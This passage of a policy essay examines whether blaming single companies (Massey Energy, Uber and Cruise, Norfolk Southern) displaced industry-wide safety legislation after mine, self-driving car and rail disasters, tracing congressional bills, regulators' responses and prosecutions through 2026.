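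The Republicans' argument combined the claim that Massey was an exception with the claim that MSHA had failed to use its powers. The second claim is an industry-wide explanation, since an agency that doesn't enforce the law at one company's mines may not be enforcing it at others. The Republicans had good evidence for it. Kline cited the Labor Department's inspector general, who had found that MSHA took at least ten mines off its list of potential repeat offenders for reasons unrelated to safety. The inspector general had also found that 56 per cent of experienced inspectors had missed mandatory retraining.

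George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the committee and sponsored the bill, replied that MSHA had used its powers on Massey without success. Upper Big Branch was "a perfect example of how current law is inadequate", he said in July. The agency had proposed millions of dollars in fines. By his account, it had closed the mine seven times in the weeks before the explosion, six over ventilation. Each time, Massey corrected the problem, inspectors let the miners back in, and the violations started again.

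The 1977 mine safety act contained a stronger sanction for mines like this. Once MSHA notifies a mine that it has a pattern of violations, inspectors must clear the affected area every time they find a "significant and substantial" violation, roughly one that is reasonably likely to cause a serious injury. This continues until a complete inspection finds none. Joe Main, the head of MSHA, told the committee that the agency had not placed any mine in this status in 33 years. Under its own regulations, the agency counted only final citations, and contested citations took more than a year to settle on average. Massey contested 97 per cent of the significant and substantial violations at Upper Big Branch in 2007. MSHA also had to warn a mine in writing first, and the mine could avoid this status by cutting its violations by more than a third.

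Miller and his allies blamed Massey at least as fiercely as the Republicans did. Miller called it "an outlaw mine company", and Roberts, who supported the bill, had made the most detailed comparison between Massey and its peers. In December Nick Rahall, the Democrat whose district included the mine, asked the House not to paint the coal industry "with too broad a brush", but his conclusion was the opposite of Guthrie's. He warned of something very close to displacement. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had just announced his retirement, and Rahall said the danger wouldn't end with the departure of one "so-called 'Dark Lord'", because "another Voldemort will rise".

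### Why the bill failed

On 8 December 2010 the House voted 214 to 193 for the Robert C. Byrd Mine Safety Protection Act. The bill's sponsors had chosen a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and it fell 58 votes short. ProPublica's *House Vote 616* lists one Republican in favour and 27 Democrats against. The law firm Littler said at the time that further action was unlikely, with a new Congress about to begin.

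Opponents did use the one-firm explanation against the bill on the floor, but they also had other objections. The July version would have raised penalties for nearly every private employer in the country, not only for mines. Miller dropped that part, but Republicans still objected to new limits on firing miners, vaguer standards of criminal liability and the haste of the process. Most of the resistance to stronger mine law also predated the explosion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coal Mine Safety and Health*, the House passed a mine safety bill in 2008 over the Bush administration's opposition, and the Senate never took it up.

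The best evidence for displacement is a comparison with 2006. That year accidents at Sago, Aracoma and Darby, three mines with different owners, killed 19 men, and by June Congress had passed the MINER Act with large majorities in both parties. In 2010 an explosion at one company's mine killed more people, and Congress passed no comparable law. However, the 2006 law mostly required emergency oxygen, better communications and rescue plans. The industry had helped shape it, and it threatened executives far less than the Byrd bill did. These differences could explain why only the 2006 bill passed.

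The comparison weakens one of the opponents' arguments. MSHA published its report on Sago in May 2007, almost a year after the MINER Act became law, although Isakson recalled that Congress had taken care in 2006 to establish the cause before acting. The House, by then under Republican control, didn't return to the bill when the Upper Big Branch reports appeared in 2011 and 2012. At a later hearing, recorded in Vote Smart's *Hearing of the House Education and Workforce Committee*, a member was still asking for one part of it, the power to subpoena witnesses in an ordinary investigation. The member pointed out that Congress had already given that power to the officials who oversee the promotion of watermelons and popcorn.

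### What the prosecutors could charge

Prosecutors hadn't charged anybody when the House voted. Alpha Natural Resources, another coal company, bought Massey in June 2011 and agreed that December to pay about $209 million to avoid prosecution. Of that, $46.5 million went to the injured miners and the families of the dead. Alpha also committed at least $80 million to safety improvements and $48 million to research, and paid about $35 million in fines that Massey's mines owed, including $10.8 million for the explosion. The agreement didn't protect individuals, and over the next four years prosecutors pursued increasingly senior people at Massey.

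| Defendant | Position | Convicted of | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughie Stover | Head of security at the mine | Lying to investigators and trying to destroy records (felonies) | 3 years |
| Gary May | Superintendent at the mine | Conspiring to obstruct inspectors (felony) | 21 months |
| David Hughart | President of another Massey subsidiary | Conspiring to obstruct inspectors (felony) and to break safety standards (misdemeanour) | 42 months |
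| Don Blankenship | Chief executive of Massey | Conspiring to break safety standards (misdemeanour) | 1 year |

The chief executive was convicted of conspiring to break safety standards and sentenced to one year in prison, the shortest sentence in the case and the longest the judge could give him. Under the 1977 act, an operator who wilfully breaks a safety standard commits a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison for a first offence, even if miners die. Federal law sets no higher maximum for conspiring to commit a misdemeanour. Obstructing inspectors and lying to them are felonies, so the men who had covered up the hazards faced longer sentences.

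Blankenship had faced up to 30 years in prison, mostly on charges that after the explosion he had lied to investors and financial regulators about Massey's safety record. In December 2015 the jury acquitted him of those charges and of conspiring to obstruct inspectors. The judge added a fine of $250,000, also the maximum. Roberts had told the Senate that Blankenship earned more than $17 million in 2009; at that rate, the fine was less than a week's pay. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017 and again in 2021, when it found that prosecutors had withheld documents but that these would not have changed the verdict.

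BP's felony pleas over the deaths depended on an old maritime law that makes it a felony to cause a death aboard a vessel through neglect, and no comparable federal law covers mines.

Watzman had cited the one-year sentence in April 2010 as part of his case that existing law was sufficient. Six years later, it was the most that Blankenship, the industry's most notorious operator, could receive. This weakens the case for relying on existing law to punish bad actors, because the law has to contain a punishment they would fear. The Byrd bill would have made knowing violations that put miners at risk a felony. "Today if you do it, you get a slap on the wrist," Miller told the House. The bill couldn't have lengthened Blankenship's sentence, since Congress can't raise the penalty for a crime already committed, but it would have applied to chief executives who committed the same crime later.

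### What MSHA did without Congress

The evidence on prevention is more favorable to existing law. MSHA (2012) reviewed the agency's own conduct over the 18 months before the explosion and found that Massey had deceived inspectors. The inspectors had also overlooked defects in the mine's ventilation and roof-control plans, and the agency had not made full use of the largest fines. A computer error had kept Upper Big Branch off the list of mines due for a pattern-of-violations warning. An independent panel went further and concluded that timely enforcement of existing law would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

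The agency could also repair much of the pattern system itself, because its own regulations had done the most to disable it. Watzman told the House in July 2010 that MSHA had created the "dysfunctional system" it was now asking Congress to fix. In April 2011 MSHA put two mines on pattern status, the first in the history of the act. It had proposed a tougher rule that February. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA proposes tougher POV rule*, the main changes would be to end warning letters, stop waiting for citations to become final, and check every mine's record at least twice a year. The final version took effect in March 2013, so a mine could no longer stay off the list by contesting 97 per cent of its citations.

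The pattern rule applies to every mine in the country, but it costs a careful operator almost nothing. It is the kind of industry-wide rule that people who blame one firm would recommend, and targeting the worst mines is reasonable if they do most of the harm. MSHA also wrote a rule that affected ordinary operators. In September 2010 it required every underground coal mine to spread more rock dust in the tunnels that carry fresh air, and it made the requirement permanent the following year. Blaming Massey evidently didn't end the pressure for general rules, just as blaming BP hadn't, and again the pressure produced regulations but no statute. Regulations couldn't raise the one-year maximum or give MSHA the subpoena power it wanted.

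The pattern rule was probably still in force in late 2026. PolicyRisk's *Violation Vigilance* (2025) summarises a May 2025 notice in which MSHA asked to keep collecting information for it. Other mine safety rules are in more danger. Krivokuca's *MSHA Proposes 18 Deregulatory Rules* (2025) told the National Mining Association's members that the agency had proposed to withdraw or revise 18 regulations, and that the industry had long requested some of the changes. In January 2026 the new head of MSHA, Wayne Palmer, told a House committee that he would press on with 19 such proposals. One of them would remove district managers' discretion over what goes into a mine's ventilation plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Mine Safety Chief Commits to Regulatory Overhaul Plan* (2026).

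## Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg, 2018

Late on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its experimental self-driving system struck and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

Over the next five years, the blame narrowed to Uber and then to Vasquez. A rival company and the governor of Arizona treated the crash as Uber's failure rather than the industry's. Prosecutors later cleared Uber and charged Vasquez. BP had pleaded guilty and Massey's buyer had paid to avoid prosecution, but no prosecutor charged Uber.

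The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to do so. Vasquez, who was in that seat, had a television show streaming on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg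 at 39 miles an hour.

### What a rival and the governor said

Six days later John Krafcik, the chief executive of Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, told a convention of car dealers he was confident that Waymo's technology "would be able to handle situations like that one" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Oil executives had distanced themselves from BP in much the same way, but under questioning from Congress. An industry-wide halt would have hurt Waymo badly, because it was already carrying passengers in Arizona with nobody at the wheel and planned to start charging them that year.

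Tempe police had said that the crash was probably unavoidable, but The Detroit Bureau reported that other industry observers agreed with Krafcik that it should never have happened. Metro Magazine reported that Toyota and the start-up nuTonomy paused their own tests, while Waymo apparently carried on. Toyota said it paused because of the crash's emotional effect on its test drivers, which wasn't quite an admission that its cars might have the same fault.

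Krafcik was probably right that Uber was behind. 12News relayed a New York Times report that Uber's cars could go only about 13 miles before a human had to intervene. The Times gave Waymo's figure in California as nearly 5,600 miles. The two companies drove on different roads, and a developer can improve its figure by making the car slower to hand over control, a problem the NTSB mentions. But these factors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to 1. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking, because it worried that the Volvo's radar and its own would interfere with each other. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, concluded that the Volvo system was better able to detect a pedestrian that night.

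However, nobody outside Waymo could check Krafcik's claim, and being better than Uber didn't make Waymo safe. Consumer Reports' *Tell Uber and Waymo* gave an industry-wide explanation, saying that companies were rushing to market and skipping basic steps, and that neither Uber nor Waymo had proven its cars were safe.

On 26 March Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing. In his letter, quoted in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*, he said he expected everyone operating the technology to put public safety first and called the crash "an unquestionable failure to comply with this expectation". He could cite only an expectation because Arizona had no specific rules for testing a self-driving car with a person inside. Earlier that month he had signed an order allowing fully autonomous cars on the road with no human at the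 wheel (Fortune, 2018). Uber had already stopped its tests in every city, so the suspension changed little at first, although about half of the company's 200 cars were in Arizona, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*.

Twenty months after the crash, Arizona still hadn't changed its requirements, and the NTSB pointed out that any other developer could test there exactly as Uber had that night. The governor had punished one company and left the rules alone, which looks very much like displacement, but he would probably have resisted a general rule even if another company's car had killed Herzberg. He had been courting self-driving companies with light regulation since 2015, and had welcomed Uber's cars in 2016 when they left California after a dispute over permits.

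Pennsylvania is a useful comparison because Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh. In July 2018 the state's transport department published guidance for every developer, covering operator training, fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 miles an hour, a company needed either a second person in the front or extra training for a single operator. Officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced the guidance. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. Officials in both states knew what Uber had done, and those in Pennsylvania responded by asking more of its competitors. Pennsylvania had also had a task force working on the subject since 2016, a step Arizona's governor could have copied but didn't.

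### From the company to the driver

The Maricopa County prosecutor had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. By then, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme.

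Polk wrote eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company. Prosecutors did not reopen the question of Uber's liability afterwards. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

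Critics think Vasquez became what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), first circulated as a working paper in 2016, describes how people can assign responsibility for an automated system's failure to a human who had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The nearest human similarly absorbs the legal and moral blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the crew to interpret unreliable speed readings.

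Whether the concept fits Vasquez depends on how much control she had. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. Uber prohibited phone use while the car was moving, and Landsberg counted 23 glances at the phone in the last three minutes. But her lawyers maintained that Vasquez was only listening to the show and had been looking at a work device, Lauren Smiley reported in Wired in 2022.

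The case for Vasquez is that the job was hard to do well. People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and the NTSB describes the research on this as consistent. They get worse as the system improves, because they have fewer failures to catch. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times without a crash. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use a tablet. The cars had cameras pointed at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

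Uber had given Vasquez a task at which some operator was likely to fail sooner or later, but she could still have stopped the car. She was partly to blame, and "limited control" understates what she could have done. Elish's idea fits the punishment better. A court convicted one badly supervised employee, while nobody faced charges for removing the second operator or switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

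People who blame the crash on one distracted driver may not ask whether her company's procedures were adequate, let alone whether its competitors used the same ones. But her conviction came too late to have displaced reform, because Congress had let its self-driving bill die in 2018, almost five years before she pleaded guilty.

### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB treated Uber as "just one of many developers" testing on public roads, and criticised the regulators as well as the company. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards but had none for automated driving. NHTSA had published guidance on 12 safety topics and invited developers to describe how they handled each one, but it neither required nor evaluated these self-assessments.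 Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

The board recommended that NHTSA require the self-assessments from anyone testing on public roads and judge whether each included adequate safeguards. Landsberg wrote that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second". The NTSB also presented its findings to the Senate Commerce Committee, so senators heard the industry-wide explanation from the investigators.

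NHTSA (2020) declined in March 2020, saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve safety. The first reason has some force, since a mandatory report is of little use if nobody can tell a good one from a bad one, and the NTSB itself accepted that it is difficult to measure how well a car perceives its surroundings. But it is a weak answer to the failure in Tempe, because an official doesn't need an industry consensus to check whether a company has a second operator or watches its own camera footage. NHTSA did not argue that Uber was an exception, and would presumably have given the same answer about any developer.

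The main federal rule specific to these systems came in June 2021, under a new administration, when NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order covers the whole industry, but it applies only after a crash, and no company has to show that its car is safe before testing it. The Tempe crash was not the only reason for the order, because regulators were at least as worried about driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which ordinary customers were using every day.

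### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened, because officials had not at first seen the part of the video in which the car dragged her. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

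Cruise grounded its fleet nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The loss of permits and trust did far more damage. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

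Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024, five months after the accident, California let it expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. By July 2026 it was the country's leading operator of paid robotaxi rides, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

As in 2018, officials took one company, Cruise, off the road while its strongest rival, Waymo, kept operating. But they punished Cruise largely for concealment, which was its own conduct, so they had good reason not to suspend Waymo too. The $1.5 million penalty was for incomplete reports under the 2021 crash-reporting order. Enforcement against one company therefore depended on an existing industry-wide rule. Blaming Cruise also did not stop California from legislating. In September 2024 the state passed a law allowing police to issue notices to the manufacturer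 when a driverless car breaks traffic law. Fire crews had been complaining about both companies' cars since before the accident, which made it harder to treat Cruise as the whole problem.

### Why Congress has not passed a self-driving law

The House passed a self-driving bill in September 2017 without a recorded vote, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version, the AV START Act, a month later. The full Senate never voted on it. Uber's peers were lobbying for the Act, which makes it a poor example of a rule they wanted to avoid, although its failure is sometimes cited as evidence that blaming Uber displaced reform. The Act would have raised the number of cars a manufacturer could exempt from existing safety standards from 2,500 a year to as many as 80,000, and stopped states from setting their own performance rules. It would also have required safety reports much like the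 ones the NTSB later asked for, though NHTSA could not have kept a car off the road because of a poor report.

The main objections to the bill predate the crash. Dianne Feinstein of California and several other Democrats had already resisted quick passage because they doubted that the cars were ready and didn't want states to lose their powers before federal standards existed. Trial lawyers and their allies wanted to ensure that injured people could still sue under state law. They also worried that a passenger who had accepted an app's terms might have to take a claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These objections held the bill up, and the sponsors failed in a last attempt to attach a revised version to other legislation in December 2018.

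The bill's sponsors, John Thune and Gary Peters, said the crash showed the need for national rules. Opponents argued against the bill by saying the crash showed that the technology wasn't ready, an explanation that applied to the whole industry. If every senator had believed that Uber was a careless exception, the bill would probably have faced less opposition.

The dispute over state powers has outlasted that bill. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that its system is safe, and would then bar states from prohibiting the vehicle (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected that a draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. In February, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill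 by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her name and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

Lawmakers have found it easier to agree about trucks. In May 2026 the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that would give the government two years to write a safety standard for self-driving commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) adds that the bill would write the crash-reporting requirement into law. The House then put off its vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). CollisionWeek's *Auto Glass Safety Council Urges Congress to Strengthen Right-to-Repair Protections* (2026) shows that the companion bill on vehicle safety had no major self-driving provisions in June, and that a trade group was still lobbying to amend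 it at the end of September.

NHTSA may act first. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency wanted to define the driving skills a self-driving car must have and set tests for them before President Trump's term ends. According to Claims Journal, the plan followed a series of mishaps, several of them at Waymo, which had recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed. Other Waymo cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. These failures may have made a general standard easier to justify, because the market leader is hard to dismiss as an outlier. The agency is also loosening older rules that hinder the industry. It has proposed dropping the requirement that driverless vehicles have a manual brake pedal and, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, manual turn signals.

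## Norfolk Southern and the East Palestine derailment, 2023

On the evening of 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed on the outskirts of East Palestine, Ohio, near the Pennsylvania border. Eleven of them carried hazardous materials, and a fire broke out. Three days later, fearing an explosion, officials let contractors blow open five tank cars and burn their vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical used to make plastic. Nobody died, but residents had to leave their homes temporarily. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the wreck released more than a million gallons of hazardous materials and pollutants.

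Within four weeks of the derailment, senators from both parties had introduced a bill that would bind every large railroad. Norfolk Southern has since taken a great deal of blame and paid a lot of money, but Congress still hasn't passed the bill. So far this looks like blame displacing reform. But more than three years later, the bill is still under consideration and has the president's support, and its opponents have said very little about Norfolk Southern.

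### The case against the company

On 7 March 2023 the National Transportation Safety Board opened a special investigation of Norfolk Southern's organisation and safety culture. NTSB (2023) listed five significant accidents involving the company since December 2021. Workers had died in three of them, including one on the morning of the announcement. The board had not opened such an investigation since 2014, when it examined the commuter railroad Metro-North, according to ABC News' *NTSB to open special investigation into Norfolk Southern following recent derailments* (2023).

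A day later the US Department of Transportation (USDOT, 2023) announced that its Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, would spend 60 days assessing the company. The FRA concluded that Norfolk Southern had not fully responded to recommendations it had received the year before, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

This gives some reason to think Norfolk Southern was worse than its peers. But the board's list had no figures for other railroads, so it can't show how unusual five accidents in 15 months would be for a company that size.

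Alan Shaw, the chief executive, apologised to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee on 9 March and promised to pay for the cleanup. He supported some of the new bill's aims but wouldn't endorse all of it. No other railroad's chief executive testified alongside him, so the senators couldn't ask a competitor whether it would have run the train differently. In 2010, executives from BP's rivals had testified alongside BP's Lamar McKay.

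The harshest criticism came in June 2024, when the safety board met to approve its findings. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that Norfolk Southern had repeatedly delayed or withheld information and that she had twice threatened it with subpoenas. She called the company's conduct "unprecedented and reprehensible", according to ABC News' *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern interfered with derailment probe*. A contractor had told investigators that it kept no record of the vinyl chloride cars' temperatures, but text messages later showed that it had. Norfolk Southern replied that it had cooperated fully.

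Jared Cassity, the top safety expert at the largest rail union, had taken part in the investigation and objected to how Homendy's criticism of Norfolk Southern sounded. "She made NS sound like they're on an island by themselves," he told reporters. He thought the other large railroads were much the same, and cited Union Pacific's recent efforts to undermine a safety survey by regulators. Both could be right, since Homendy was mostly criticising what Norfolk Southern did after the derailment and Cassity was worried about how all the railroads run trains.

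### What other railroads shared

The derailment began with a wheel bearing that overheated. Railroads look for hot bearings with detectors beside the track, which compare each bearing's temperature with that of the surrounding air. The first detector the train passed read 38 degrees Fahrenheit above the air temperature. The second, at Salem, Ohio, read 103 degrees, although video showed that the bearing was already on fire. The third, in East Palestine, read 253 degrees, but by then it was too late to prevent the derailment.

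The detector reading at Salem produced only a non-critical alert at an off-site desk, and the train kept going. The FRA criticised Norfolk Southern's procedures for passing on detector readings and its "inadequate staffing" for that job, according to Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment*. These failings were the company's own, but no federal rule required the detectors or specified how a railroad should respond to them. Railroads installed them voluntarily and chose their own alarm thresholds, according to Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024).

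The railroads' response to the derailment suggests that Norfolk Southern's threshold was not unusually lax. In March 2023 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's main trade group, announced that all the large railroads would stop a train if a bearing measured more than 170 degrees above the air temperature. Norfolk Southern already told its crews to stop and inspect at 170, so the new common threshold would not have stopped the train at Salem either.

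The tank cars were an even more industry-wide problem. According to Roll Call, investigators found that the train included outdated cars, which typically lack safety features that are now standard. Tank cars mostly belong to shippers and leasing companies and travel over many railroads' tracks. A railroad generally has to accept a hazardous shipment if the car meets federal standards, so Norfolk Southern could not have just refused the older cars, and removing them from service requires a rule that covers the whole industry.

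The decision to burn the vinyl chloride is the hardest part of the disaster to blame on the industry as a whole. Investigators found that the tank cars were cooling and that Norfolk Southern and its contractors had withheld information provided by Oxy Vinyls, which made the chemical. Oxy Vinyls' experts were certain the feared reaction wasn't happening. The officials who approved the burn said nobody had told them they had another option. Norfolk Southern maintained that it had other reasons for concern, including malfunctioning pressure-relief devices. Even here, first responders lacked good guidance on when to burn off a tank car's contents, and they could not read earlier reports on the subject because railroads had insisted the information was sensitive.

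Norfolk Southern handled the aftermath badly, and it may well have handled the warning at Salem worse than another railroad would have. But failed bearings are the most common mechanical cause of train accidents, and another company's train could have set off the same alert while pulling the same kind of tank car. At the meeting where Homendy delivered her rebuke, the safety board made more than two dozen recommendations, including that the FRA set standards for bearing detectors and for how railroads respond to their alerts.

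### What Norfolk Southern paid

In April 2024 Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle a class action by residents and businesses. A month later it reached a settlement with the federal government that the Justice Department valued at more than $310 million. According to Insurance Journal, this settlement included a $15 million civil penalty and $57.1 million for the government's past cleanup costs. Much of the rest was for further cleanup and for monitoring health and water. In 2025 a jury refused to make GATX, the leasing company that owned the car with the failed bearing, contribute to the $600 million.

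Norfolk Southern has put its total spending on the derailment at more than $2 billion, and the federal penalty was less than 1 per cent of that. Most of the money covered damage, which the company would have had to pay for no matter how careful its rivals were. Its chief executive, Alan Shaw, lost his job in September 2024 because of a relationship with the company's chief lawyer, not because of the derailment.

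Some politicians wanted both to punish Norfolk Southern and to set rules for all railroads, and saw no conflict between the two. In a single statement after the safety board's meeting, Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, called for Congress to pass her rail safety bill and to hold Norfolk Southern accountable (Office of Rep. Sykes, 2024). She also said the bill would strengthen the rules on wheel bearings, which a settlement with one railroad could not do.

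### The Railway Safety Act

Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act on 1 March 2023. It would have set standards for bearing detectors and inspections, tightened the rules for trains carrying hazardous materials, raised the maximum fines and required at least two people on most freight trains. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a revised version in May, with only two Republicans voting for it. The full Senate never voted on it. In the House, Sam Graves of Missouri, the Republican who chaired the transport committee, wanted to wait for the safety board's report. The report came out only six months before that Congress ended, and the bill expired at the end of the session.

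The settlements came about a year after the committee vote, so they can't explain why the bill stalled. ABC News attributed the delay to resistance from Republicans and the railroads. John Thune, who had sponsored the self-driving bill that failed in 2018, called the rail bill a "stalking horse for onerous regulatory mandates and union giveaways". He became Senate majority leader in January 2025, which gave him considerable control over what the Senate voted on. By then Brown had lost his seat and Vance was about to become vice president.

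Senators reintroduced the bill in February 2026, and Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced a House version in March. The bill got furthest in May, when Graves's committee took up a $580 billion highway bill. Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, offered most of Deluzio's bill as an amendment. President Trump had endorsed it on social media that week. The committee adopted the amendment by 54 votes to 11 over Graves's objections, then approved the whole bill, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*. Ten Republicans and one independent cast the votes against the amendment.

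The rail measure met more resistance in the Senate. In July Trump's transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to attach it to the full highway bill or to a temporary extension of existing law. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, who chairs the Senate public works committee and had opposed the 2010 mine safety bill as a House member, said she was leaning against adding it to an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). A week later she was planning to extend existing law to 11 December (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). On 2 September Trump signed an extension to that date (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*).

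In early December 2026 the House hadn't voted on the highway bill. In *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, Land Line expected another extension, which would leave the negotiations to the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027. The rail measure will then need new sponsors or at least a new bill number. Democrats won control of both chambers in November but will have fewer than 60 Senate seats. Graves and Nehls are leaving the House. Rick Larsen of Washington, the Democrat likely to take over the committee, may start from the 2026 text or write a new one. The measure's chances are probably better than in 2025, but the Senate has been the obstacle from the start.

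### What the opponents argued

Most of the recorded objections to the bill are about cost. Graves said it would cost Americans "billions", singled out the requirement for two-person crews, and argued that automated track inspection had made the railroads safer. Ian Jefferies, the AAR's president, predicted higher prices for farmers, manufacturers and consumers, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. The trade group for short line railroads, the small companies that connect local customers to the main network, also objected to the cost. Its president said in FreightWaves' *Short line rail hits T&I truck benefits, costly safety mandates* that its members were not the bill's direct targets but would still face "costly and inflexible mandates".

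Free-market groups added that the bill served the unions. Americans for Tax Reform called it "a handout to union bosses". In 2023 the Competitive Enterprise Institute had helped lead a coalition letter pointing out that the derailed train had a crew of three, so a two-person minimum could not have prevented the accident. This is a good argument against presenting the crew requirement as a response to East Palestine, but it doesn't apply to the bill's provisions on detectors and tank cars.

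In May 2026 the National Taxpayers Union and its allies went further, claiming in a letter (NTU, 2026) that extensive evidence showed no connection between crew size and accidents, and that a second crew member would double labour costs where one was enough. Both points are weaker than they sound because, as CEI's coalition had acknowledged, two-person crews were already the standard on large railroads under union agreements. There are therefore few one-person freight trains to compare them with. The requirement would still have a real cost, but mostly because it would stop railroads from cutting jobs in future, not because they would have to hire more people now.

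Jefferies complained more broadly that the bill included "extraneous mandates" unrelated to the causes of accidents like East Palestine, and he was partly right. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026), the text put before the committee, has a section on trains that block road crossings, which had nothing to do with the derailment. It also has sections on defect detectors and high-hazard trains, which were relevant to it. A shorter bill limited to the safety board's findings might have been harder to oppose. It would still have met some resistance, because CEI's coalition had also objected that the detector requirements would lock in today's technology.

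Jefferies also said that 2025 had been the safest year in the history of freight rail on several measures, including derailments. Fewer derailments mean fewer chances of a chemical fire, but the total is a poor guide to how bad the next derailment will be, for much the same reason that BP's injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Some of the improvement may have come from detectors that the railroads promised to install because of East Palestine.

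### Did anyone call Norfolk Southern an exception?

These opponents defended the whole industry's record. None of them argued that Norfolk Southern was the problem and the other railroads were fine, and *Protecting Affordability and Innovation*, CEI's coalition letter of January 2026, doesn't mention the company. Some opponents treated the derailment as unrepresentative. *Public safety needs follow-through, not symbolism*, a 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complained that a single dramatic accident had dominated the debate.

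In Brändström and Kuipers's terms, this treats the derailment as an isolated incident. It leads to the same conclusion as blaming one company, that existing rules are good enough, but it doesn't require anyone to accuse Norfolk Southern or any settlement to satisfy the public. Prosecuting or clearing the company would do little to strengthen the argument.

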